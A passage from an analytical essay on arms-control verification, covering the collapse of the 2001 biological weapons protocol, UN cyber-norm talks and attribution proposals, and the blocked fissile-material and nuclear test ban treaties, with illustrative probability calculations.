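Deterrence by random visits is harder to defend with numbers. An organisation that made 120 visits a year among 5,000 sites would have a 2.4 per cent chance each year of visiting a given violator, and a 1.9 per cent chance of both visiting and recognising it. By the formula used for secret nuclear tests, that would deter a government only if it stood to lose about 51 times as much from being caught as it gained from an undetected year of work. Over ten years the chance of detection rises to about 18 per cent. Pearson's side could reply that the calculation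 leaves out the burdens visits place on a cheat, which must either hide the work at a declared site and keep a cover story ready for inspectors, or build a secret site and give up the use of its best laboratories.

### The American rejection, premise by premise

On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text "even with changes".

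Mahley first claimed that inspections would not work. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and decided that even these would not provide useful, accurate or complete information. He offered no data, and the Soviet and Iraqi cases are evidence against the claim if he meant it as a general rule. The claim is more plausible for visits to sites that nobody had a reason to suspect.

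His next premise was that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that they opened, closed and moved so often that no list would stay accurate. This is probably his best point, because declarations are mainly useful when leaving a site off them counts as a violation. If a state may lawfully omit most of its laboratories, finding an undeclared one does not show that the state broke the rules.

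Mahley then argued that negotiators had been wrong to model the protocol on the chemical weapons treaty. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants. Inspectors can visit each plant regularly, and a plant missing from the list attracts suspicion. By contrast, almost any biological site of some size could be turned to weapons work. This explains the difference that Vaynman and Volpe's ratings miss. Both industries are dual use and spread through the economy, but the dangerous part of the chemical industry is concentrated in a few places.

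From this he concluded that visits would deter nobody. States would declare an almost random selection of sites, inspectors would visit a random selection of those, and most visits would take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely violators. The arithmetic above largely supports his claim that detection was unlikely. But his objection to where the visits would take place assumes that everyone agrees on who the likely violators are. A government that distrusted the United States would have found visits to American laboratories useful.

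The next two premises concerned secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described. Full declarations would show an enemy where American defences were weak, and partial declarations would let a violator hide offensive work among the exceptions. Mahley said that even a plant's capacity or equipment layout could be valuable to a company's competitors. Managed access might make things worse, because a company that covered its equipment would look as if it had something to hide.

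The claim that inspectors would learn nothing useful is compatible with the claim that they would learn too much. A visitor can easily see the size of a tank and the layout of a company's production line, but it is much harder to see what the work is for.

The remaining premises were about politics and drafting. Mahley said that parts of the text broke conditions needed for Senate approval, so the United States probably couldn't have joined even if it had liked the rest. He conceded that some of those conditions could in theory allow abuse by others. He also objected to demands that members give up their export controls, to definitions that would have narrowed the original ban, and to limits on investigating disease outbreaks.

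Some of the premises do not support his conclusion that no change to the text would help, because negotiators could have rewritten the clauses on biodefence, ratification and definitions. Only the claims about what inspectors can see, the number of sites and the failure of the chemical model imply that the whole approach was hopeless. Those claims apply best to random visits and much less to investigations of a suspected attack, where inspectors would start with sick people and a known location.

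The American position was also somewhat circular. Mahley complained that the text was too weak to catch anyone, but acknowledged that it included several protections for biodefence that the United States had demanded. Each protection reduced the protocol's risk to American laboratories but also made it less useful against foreign ones.

### How the talks ended, and what else stood in the way

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, and it stopped soon after Mahley's speech. The convention's members held a review conference that November. On its last day, 7 December 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. Other delegations were furious, and the conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration. When it resumed in 2002, members agreed only to hold annual meetings on narrower subjects.

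The change from the Clinton to the Bush administration in January better explains why Washington ended the talks so abruptly than why it disliked the text. The Clinton administration had kept negotiating, but Mahley said that the United States had raised the same concerns since 1995, and much of his case concerned laboratories and factories that any administration would have wanted to protect.

Concern about trade secrets contributed to the protocol's failure, but probably would not have defeated it alone. American chemical companies had accepted international inspections a few years earlier. The drug industry had more to lose, because a new medicine can depend on a single strain of microbe, and it had less to gain from a treaty. But it had not refused every kind of inspection, so it might have accepted a protocol limited to investigations.

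Biodefence was a more serious obstacle than the public knew in July. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In a project called Bacchus, a Pentagon agency had bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada, where it made harmless bacteria. The government said this work was defensive and legal. It may well have been legal under a rule that judges work by its purpose, but inspectors who found a bomblet in another country would hardly have accepted that explanation. Bacchus also supported Mahley's point about indistinguishable equipment, since its builders wanted to know whether anyone would notice such a factory.

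Export controls also divided the negotiators, and better inspection rules could not have settled this dispute because it was about trade and sovereignty. Several developing countries wanted the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates controls on sensitive biological and chemical exports, to stop applying its controls to members of the protocol. They saw the controls as discrimination against states that had already promised not to make weapons. Mahley said that one demand made in the week of his speech was to end all such parallel arrangements once the protocol took effect. He called American policy on this point completely inflexible.

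Some other governments had their own reasons not to finish the protocol. Earlier that year China, Iran and Pakistan, among others, had wanted to keep negotiating from the old bracketed draft instead of Tóth's compromise, the composite text. Russia had pressed for precise definitions and quantities, which the United States thought would narrow the ban. Because the United States refused, these governments never had to say whether they would accept the result. But many other delegations had spoken in favour of the composite text, so it would be wrong to assume that everyone was privately relieved.

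The protocol's supporters could have gone ahead without the United States, as most of the world's governments had done when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Some delegates wanted the Ad Hoc Group to continue, and Richard Guthrie writes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (CBW Events, 2025) that it could have done so if it had not needed consensus. But a separate treaty would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme. Its members would have opened their laboratories to visits without being able to visit American ones.

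The American refusal was enough to stop the talks under the consensus rule, but American agreement would not have guaranteed a treaty. The delegations would still have disagreed about export controls, and the number of biological sites would still have limited what random visits could achieve.

### Back to the question of 1992

For two decades, members of the convention mostly avoided discussing verification. In 2022 they set up a new working group to consider how to strengthen the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. The group also works by consensus.

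In September 2025 President Trump surprised delegates by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Some experts on the convention now believe that dual use may make true verification impossible, and Fluegel reports that none of them expects AI alone to solve this problem. He still valued the speech as a political signal from a country that had resisted verification since 2001.

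The United States has done little to back up the signal. The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no paper on the subject to the working group that December. At a lunchtime event in Geneva, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI might help, such as filling in the convention's voluntary annual reports, flagging risky research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* notes that DiNanno turned to verification itself only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

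The false-alarm problem would also apply to an AI system. If five of 5,000 sites were violators and the system detected 80 per cent of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,250 innocent sites for half its alarms to be correct. Nobody has enough confirmed examples of secret weapons programmes to test a system to that standard. An AI system could more realistically search public information for hints of a secret programme, a use Fluegel mentions. This could help inspectors choose sites better than at random, but they would still have to visit them.

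The working group has made slow progress on a report for the convention's next review conference, in 2027. It failed to finish in December 2025, having agreed on about half the draft. In February 2026 there was clear consensus that the review conference should create another group, open to all members, to study compliance and verification, but delegations disagreed about the scope of its work. The draft referred only to "possible legally-binding measures", and some objected that no verification system can be effective unless it is legally binding. The United States wanted to restrict verification to the articles that forbid biological weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted to include the article on peaceful cooperation, which revived the old quarrel over exports.

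CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session, delegations had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the text, including almost all the paragraphs on what the verification group would discuss. They were further from agreement than that figure suggests, because no paragraph binds members until they adopt the whole report, and they had set aside some of the hardest issues, including how far later decisions should require consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

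The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they do, and the review conference agrees, the new group will consider which methods could contribute to verification, much the same question VEREX answered in 1993.

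## Acts that cannot be counted or openly traced: cyber norms

Inspectors under the biological weapons protocol would have had buildings to visit, but there may be no site to inspect when a government breaks into another country's computers to spy, steal or cause damage. The government also usually denies having done it. Every UN member has still endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyber operations, and a permanent UN forum began to discuss them in 2026, but no organisation checks whether states follow them.

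### The UN talks from 1998 to 2026

Russia raised the subject at the UN in 1998 with a resolution on information security. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, and it did little more than ask governments for their views. From 2004 small groups of government experts took over the work, six of them in all, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). (ICT stands for information and communications technologies, the UN's usual term.)

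The fourth group, whose twenty members included the United States, Russia and China, wrote the eleven norms in 2015. Some are prohibitions. A state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or harm the emergency teams that repair its networks after an attack. Under other norms, a state should help, for instance by reporting software flaws or answering a victim's request for assistance. *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft policy paper, calls the prohibitions "norms of inaction". A state complies with them by not doing something, which makes compliance hard to demonstrate.

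*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), points out that the norms do not forbid espionage. The experts who wrote the norms also said that accusations against states should be substantiated, but did not say who would judge the evidence.

*Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (Healey and Maurer, 2016) suggested that 2015 could be called the year of global cyber norms. But the next group of experts broke up in June 2017 without a report. The American delegate complained that some members would not say how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applied to cyber operations. The Cuban delegate replied that such language would help turn cyberspace into a theatre of war.

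In 2018 the General Assembly divided the work between a new expert group sponsored by the United States and a working group sponsored by Russia and open to every member. Each group agreed on a report in 2021. Through the open group, all UN members endorsed the 2015 norms, and CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* therefore describes the norms as politically binding. A second open working group finished on 11 July 2025. According to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, one of its main results was the first permanent UN body on the subject, usually called the Global Mechanism.

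The Global Mechanism spent much of its first year on procedure. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* (2026) reports that the opening session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the two working groups. In July members adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed diplomats from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the groups. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the members that wanted the full membership to choose the leaders instead.

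Members also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. According to EU Cyber Direct, a single objection was enough, and the objector did not have to give a reason. Many of the excluded organisations run networks or study attacks on them. The Mechanism decides by consensus and has no power to investigate an incident.

### The Russian and Chinese drafts

Russia and China have wanted different rules. In 2011, and again in January 2015, they and several Central Asian states sent the General Assembly a draft code of conduct. The first version would have had states cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political and social stability. The second would have had them pledge not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs. Western governments objected that such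 language would justify censorship.

Russia also wants a treaty. It published a draft convention in 2011 and, with a few allies, circulated a new outline in 2023. At the July 2026 session its delegation again called for legally binding agreements. According to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian association that took part in the preparatory talks, the Mechanism's most important function is to move towards binding obligations. (The UN did adopt a convention on cybercrime in 2024, which began as a Russian proposal, but it deals with police cooperation against criminals, not with operations by governments.)

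Davis and colleagues report that the United States has explicitly said it would not support an arms control treaty or a ban for cyber capabilities. The usual reason, which Eichensehr (2020) gives in *Cyberattack Attribution*, is that a treaty constrains only law-abiding states if nobody can reliably detect violations.

That argument also applies to the voluntary norms, which nobody verifies either. But a government can stop following a voluntary norm as soon as others break it, so an unverified norm puts it at less of a disadvantage than an unverified treaty would. The code of conduct did not resolve the American objection, because it was also voluntary and would have created no body to check compliance.

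### Naming an attacker and checking a limit

Attribution means working back from an incident to establish who carried out the operation. It differs from verification, which means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping a limit, although people often treat attribution as the cyber version of verification.

An intruder can route a cyber operation through rented computers in several countries, so a violation may be obvious even when no one knows who committed it. This problem hardly arose in the test ban talks, since an explosion under Nevada could only be American.

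Investigators may also know the culprit without knowing whether it broke a rule. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. Charney and colleagues note that if a stolen design also has military uses, an accuser would have to prove the purpose of the theft. The norm on critical infrastructure forbids damaging it. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers had gained access to American energy and water networks, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. It is debatable whether keeping such access without doing damage breaks the norm.

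Attribution cannot show that a state is complying, either. Suppose, for illustration, that a state carries out three forbidden operations a year, victims discover 40 per cent of them, and investigators publicly name the culprit in half of those. Each operation then has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an accusation, and the state has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of going a year without one. A year without accusations would therefore be weak evidence that the state had complied.

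### The proposed attribution bodies

Several organisations have proposed a body that would investigate serious cyberattacks and say who was responsible. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested a council of states in 2014. Charney and colleagues wanted a body like the IAEA, where experts from governments and companies would work together. In a study paid for by Microsoft, Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would not include governments.

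| | Atlantic Council, 2014 | Charney and colleagues, 2016 | Davis and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States | Technical experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society | 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research bodies |
| Cases | Illegal campaigns by states | Significant attacks, at first under a few norms | Major attacks that victims submit |
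| Result | A consensus finding and a process for settling the dispute | A technical analysis, which it might publish | A public report with a confidence level |
| Part in enforcement | Some | None | None |

Microsoft later moved closer to the RAND design. Its paper *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* describes a non-governmental body that could consult government experts, but whose reports no government could veto.

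Davis and colleagues describe their procedure in the most detail. A victim would ask for an investigation and give the consortium access to its network records under a confidentiality agreement. A minority of members could accept a case, as at the US Supreme Court. A team, often of fewer than ten people, would study the evidence, members would analyse it independently, and others would look for flaws in the result. The accused and other interested parties could respond before publication. If members disagreed, the report would include both majority and minority opinions.

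The consortium would generally give technical evidence more weight than political motive, and would discount technical evidence that is easy to fake. In a hypothetical case, investigators put the probability that a certain state was behind an attack at 20 per cent, then find that the code resembles the state's earlier tools. If they expect such a match in 60 per cent of attacks by that state and 2 per cent of attacks by others, the probability rises to 88 per cent. But if other attackers sometimes imitate the state, so that 12 per cent of their attacks match, the probability rises only to 56 per cent.

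An intelligence agency may also have intercepted a message that is fifty times more likely if the state is guilty than if it is innocent. The agency can then be 98 per cent sure of the state's guilt, while everyone relying on the published evidence is still only 56 per cent sure. According to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*, John Davis, the study's lead author, accepted that some cases would never reach high confidence without intelligence, but thought that a reputation for independence mattered more.

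### Why governments stayed away

None of the proposals for these bodies reached a negotiation, so governments never formally rejected them. Governments' legal positions are the best guide to how they would have responded. According to CCDCOE's *Attribution*, Australia, France, Germany and several others hold that each state decides for itself whether to attribute an operation and has no duty to publish its decision. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands also deny any legal duty to reveal the evidence behind an accusation.

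Eichensehr thinks these four governments chose their words to stop such a duty from developing. A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation. A government that calls releasing evidence a policy choice can publish some one year without being obliged to publish any the next.

Davis and colleagues wanted to keep governments out for three reasons. States often rely on evidence that they will not share, they make accusations for political purposes, and they would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own operations. Charney and colleagues also expected states to be reluctant, but hoped to overcome this with technical expertise and a staff that included people from all five permanent members of the Security Council. That might have made the body look fairer, but it would not have stopped states from steering it away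 from their own operations.

Government reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because the RAND consortium did not require governments' consent. It relied on victims willing to open their networks and companies willing to accuse governments. Charney and colleagues explain that both often keep quiet because an accusation prompts the attacker to change its methods, and the attacking government may be one of the company's customers.

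### Removing one obstacle at a time

The cyber case has at least five obstacles. We can roughly judge how much of the failure each one explains by imagining it gone while the others remain.

A cyber weapon is a program that its owner can copy in seconds and store anywhere, so inspectors could never show that a state had given up its last copy. It may also be hard to tell apart from the software that security firms use to test their clients' defences. Charney and colleagues complain that export controls on intrusion tools caught this testing software too. Even if inspectors could count code as they count missiles, governments would still refuse to let them see it. These problems matter mainly for limits on tools. The 2015 norms limit what states do, and people notice effects such as a city losing power even if nobody finds the code.

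Governments would refuse to declare their cyber tools because many depend on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can fix it and the tool stops working, whereas a missile still flies after an inspector has measured it. This is an extreme form of the transparency-security trade-off, since an honest declaration would disarm the state that made it. Even if states could declare their tools without losing them, negotiators could compare inventories but nobody could detect undeclared copies. Either problem alone is enough to prevent a verified limit on tools.

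Reliance on secret intelligence affects the attribution of attacks more than it affects limits on tools. Investigators have sometimes attributed attacks without such intelligence. In 2013 the security company Mandiant blamed a Chinese army unit for break-ins at 141 organisations and released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as internet addresses and digital fingerprints of the malicious code. China called the accusation groundless. Davis and colleagues describe similar reactions outside cyberspace. International investigators published detailed evidence on the sinking of a South Korean warship in 2010 and the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner in 2014. Most outsiders found the evidence credible, but North Korea and Russia denied responsibility. If all the evidence could be made public, an attribution body would be much more useful to third parties, but states would still have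 reasons not to submit to it.

States also disagree about what they are trying to control. American and European officials mostly mean computers and networks, while Russia and China include the information that passes through them. Коммерсантъ's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the July session, reports an official view that the greatest danger is using technology to undermine sovereignty and interfere in internal affairs. This dispute explains the lack of a treaty better than the lack of an inspectorate. A treaty would be easier to draft if everyone agreed to cover only infrastructure, but the norm protecting infrastructure that states agreed to in 2015 has no verifier.

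The last obstacle is that leading states want to keep using these tools. In 2017 US intelligence agencies counted more than thirty countries developing offensive cyber programmes. After hackers stole millions of US government personnel records, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and added that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Eichensehr cites his remark in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* as an example of why governments are wary of condemning what they do themselves.

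If governments lost interest in the tools, they would have much less to fear from an attribution body. Removing this obstacle would probably help more than removing any other, but it might still not produce a verification body. Copies of the tools would still be impossible to find, so a cyber treaty could end up like the 1972 ban on germ weapons, which had no inspectors and which the Soviet Union broke.

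### Public accusation as a substitute

Some writers think that governments and companies can enforce the norms well enough by naming violators themselves. Eichensehr argues that the existing mix of accusers has advantages that a central body might lose, though she does not oppose creating one. Her main example is the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee. The security company CrowdStrike accused Russia in June 2016, and other companies soon agreed. The American government made the same accusation in October 2016, imposed sanctions that December and indicted Russian officers in July 2018. Britain, Australia and New Zealand also accused Russia in October 2018. Each accuser could speak as soon as it was ready, and anyone who distrusted one could check its claim against the others.

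The Stimson Center (2025) similarly argues that deterring attacks depends mainly on political resolve, because only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate.

A system of separate accusers works best among allies. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia, which its allies had attributed to Russia. The ministry admitted that it did not have the primary forensic evidence but said it had no reason to doubt its allies. A government outside the alliance would have had less reason to believe them. Egloff also warns in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that more public attribution is not always better and that its risks are often poorly understood.

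Eichensehr proposes a legal duty to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check an accusation. Unlike a limit on cyber operations, this duty would be easy to verify, because anyone could see whether the accuser had published something. It would also make it harder for a government to invent an attack on its own power grid, blame a rival and then claim that power grids are legitimate targets.

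There is little evidence that the norms have changed what states do. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on members to be guided by the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and, by the White House's estimate, did about $10 billion in damage. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military. CSIS concludes from experience since 2015 that agreeing on norms is not enough.

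The most promising case is the 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial cyber theft. The security company FireEye reported that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in the two years to mid-2016. However, the decline started in 2014, before the agreement and around the time the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. If the indictment contributed to the decline, the case is better evidence for public accusation than for agreed norms. The improvement may not have lasted, since by late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

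UNIDIR reports that governments at the July 2026 session complained that states were increasingly using criminals and activists as proxies so they could deny involvement. Accusations also increase when investigators get better at finding intruders, so these complaints do not prove that the norms have failed. Measuring a trend in conduct would require estimating how many operations go undetected, but the companies and governments that now make the accusations see only part of the activity.

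## Rules that let one state block a treaty

The UN's new cyber forum works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Similar rules have delayed arms treaties for decades. A veto point is a person, state or legislature whose refusal alone can stop an agreement. The Security Council veto that Baruch and Gromyko disagreed about in 1946 concerned punishment for violating a treaty already in force, but other veto points come earlier and can prevent a verification body from opening.

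In a negotiating forum that works by consensus, any member can stop the talks. Once governments have signed a treaty, each must ratify it, which often requires a vote in its legislature. A refusal to ratify normally keeps only that country out. But every treaty sets conditions for its entry into force, the point at which it becomes binding. If those conditions require particular states to ratify, any one of them can stop the treaty from binding anybody.

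### The ban on making fissile material

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members, is the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms treaties. In March 1995 it agreed to negotiate a verifiable ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. Its members disagreed about whether the ban should also cover material that states already had. Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who drew up the mandate, let them raise the question during the talks.

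The Conference on Disarmament set up a committee to negotiate a fissile material treaty in August 1998, but that year's session ended a few weeks later. All members have to agree on a programme of work every year, and in 1999 they did not revive the committee. China and Russia wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, which the United States opposed. In May 2009 all the members accepted a programme that included the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out. Negotiations still have not begun, according to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*.

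For part of this time the United States did not want the treaty verified. In 2004 the Bush administration said that effective inspections would cost too much and would have to be so extensive that they could endanger the security of the inspected states. In 2006 it proposed a short treaty with no inspectors. Inspectors can check production at a few large plants, but the American navy runs its submarines on highly enriched uranium. A treaty would presumably still allow this, and inspectors would need some way to confirm that none of the navy's uranium went into bombs. President Obama returned to the goal of a verified ban in 2009.

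Pakistan objects that the treaty would stop future production but leave existing stocks alone. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, reports that Pakistan considers it discriminatory and harmful to the strategic balance in South Asia. Pakistan's main worry is India, which has a large amount of plutonium outside international inspection. Since 2008 India has also been able to import uranium for its power stations, which leaves more of its own ore for weapons. A production ban would stop Pakistan from catching up.

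Other nuclear powers would give up much less under the treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had announced by 1996 that they had stopped making fissile material for weapons. In 2026 the American representative complained that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without such a moratorium, according to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research centre.

Pakistani diplomats deny that their country is the real obstacle. In a speech reported by the newspaper Dawn, ambassador Zamir Akram pointed out that the Conference had no consensus on nuclear disarmament either. Pakistan took over the Conference's rotating presidency in August 2026. Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports that Pakistan's representative compared the Conference to a bus, which is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a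 destination.

Some evidence supports him. Different governments have held up the treaty at different times, and other opponents may now leave the blocking to Pakistan. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a later draft dropped or weakened wording on dismantling or converting plants that make fissile material, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Pakistan has never joined that treaty, so some other government must have wanted the change. But the history also counts against the consensus rule, because the rule requires all 65 governments to be willing in the same year and again the next.

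### How the test ban came to depend on 44 states

Between 1994 and 1996, the Conference on Disarmament negotiated the complete nuclear test ban that Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on. One of the last disputes was over which states had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* traces how the negotiators reached a rule that few of them liked.

Britain, China and Russia insisted that the treaty take effect only after the five recognised nuclear powers had ratified it, along with India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. British officials thought a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. The United States and many smaller powers preferred a list of required states with a waiver, so that supporters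 could go ahead if one state held out.

In May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, put a different list in his draft. It named the 37 states that would host the main seismic stations or the radionuclide laboratories, on the theory that hosting one implied a commitment to the treaty. India, which the rule was meant to bind, called such tactics coercive and on 26 June withdrew all its stations from the planned network.

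The final treaty instead requires ratification by 44 named states before it can enter into force. These are the Conference members that took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. India complained that no multilateral negotiation had ever before denied a country its right of voluntary consent (United Nations, 1996). It then blocked the text in the Conference, which decides by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still needed India's ratification to enter into force.

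The states that have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty cannot easily fix this problem, because members can propose amendments only after the treaty enters into force (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). Until then, they can hold conferences to encourage other states to ratify. They held the fourteenth in 2025.

### The Senate in 1999 and Russia in 2023

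On 13 October 1999 the US Senate voted 48 to 51 on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), short of the two-thirds needed for approval. The News International's *CTBT the unfinished agenda* gives verification as the main reason for the refusal. Opponents also doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them. Sixty-two senators had signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, so some of the 51 may not have been firmly opposed, but 34 votes against would have been enough to defeat the treaty.

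This treaty names the United States as a country that must ratify it before it can take effect. Those senators therefore kept it from binding any country, whereas under most treaties they could have kept out only their own.

Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. It cited the United States' failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. If a treaty can take effect only after every named state ratifies, the states that ratify early must therefore stay committed while they wait for the rest.

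The CTBTO (2026) counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga in July 2026. Thirty-five of the 44 named states have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has withdrawn its ratification, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

According to the dates in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 26 of the 44 states ratified before the Senate's vote. Nine more have ratified since, not counting Russia, most recently Indonesia in February 2012. The Senate's vote may have discouraged some governments, but ratifications would have slowed anyway, because the most willing states tend to ratify first.

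### The odds that 44 states all ratify

If each of n named states ratifies with probability p, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all of them ratify is pⁿ. In this table, the five states are the recognised nuclear powers, and the eight also include India, Israel and Pakistan.

| Chance that each state ratifies | All 5 ratify | All 8 ratify | All 44 ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 92% | 64% |
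| 98% | 90% | 85% | 41% |
| 95% | 77% | 66% | 10% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 1% |

If a treaty needs all 44 of a group of states to ratify it, each must be about 98.4 per cent likely to do so for the treaty to have an even chance of entering into force. If any 65 ratifications were enough, the treaty would almost certainly enter into force even if each of the world's 190 or so countries had only a 50 per cent chance of ratifying.

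The states do not decide independently. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean that it was waiting for India to sign. Russia pointed to the United States. If the average chance of ratifying stays the same, links like these make unanimous ratification more likely, because the states tend to accept or refuse together. For example, suppose relations between the great powers are equally likely to be good or bad, and each state has a 99 per cent chance of ratifying if they are good and a 91 per cent chance if they are bad. The average is still 95 per cent, but the chance that all 44 ratify rises from 10 to about 33 per cent.

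The same links between states' decisions also mean that when a treaty fails, more states refuse to ratify it. The test ban treaty has nine refusals among the 44 states that must ratify it. If each state had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, nine or more refusals would happen only about once in 3,600 tries.

The calculation also assumes that every state is equally likely to ratify, and correcting this lowers the odds. Suppose three of the 44 states each have only a 30 per cent chance of ratifying, and the rest have a high enough chance to keep the average at 95 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that all 44 ratify falls to about 2 per cent. This was probably the more important correction in 1996, since India had announced its refusal before the treaty opened for signature.

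Rivals face a version of the sequencing problem when each waits for the other to ratify. Some delegations suggested letting a state ratify on condition that the treaty would not bind it until a named rival had also ratified. India and Pakistan could then each have ratified without being bound before the other, but nobody formally proposed this.

### A sensor network without a treaty in force

The test ban treaty provides for a verification body that cannot exist until the treaty takes effect. On 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the signatories created a preparatory commission. People usually mean this commission when they say "the CTBTO."

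The signatories created the Preparatory Commission through the *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), so it did not have to wait for any state to ratify the treaty. The resolution gave the commission legal standing as an international organisation and let it operate the monitoring stations and data centre provisionally. The signatories pay for it on roughly the same scale as their UN dues, and one that falls a year behind loses its vote. Members try to reach consensus, but no member has a veto, because two-thirds of those voting can decide a matter of substance after a 24-hour delay.

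By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories. Within hours of a suspected test, every signatory receives an estimate of its location, time and depth. The network detected all of North Korea's declared tests.

States that have not ratified the treaty also take part. The commission certified a station in China in 2025 and recertified one in the United States. Hosting a station is a much smaller concession than admitting inspectors, because a seismometer reveals very little about the country around it and governments get benefits in return, such as faster tsunami warnings.

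However, the commission depends on goodwill. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed a formal agreement or arrangement covering their stations. At the end of 2025, the commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 per cent a year earlier. Its $139 million budget can absorb some late payments but not the loss of a major contributor.

Above all, the commission lacks the power to carry out on-site inspections. Until the treaty is in force, there is no executive council to approve them and states have no duty to admit inspectors. Once it is in force, any member will be able to request an inspection. The council will have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. Inspectors will arrive within six days of the request and can stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. The inspected state will be able to shield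 unrelated secrets but not refuse the inspection.

The commission still trains people to carry out inspections. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts held a practice inspection in the Namibian desert with some 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Similar exercises took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

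In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, urges the nuclear powers to adopt voluntary checks at their test sites until real inspections can begin. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Only those three governments would need to consent, but the United States has accused Russia and China of secret testing.

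### Whether the rule or the opposition is to blame

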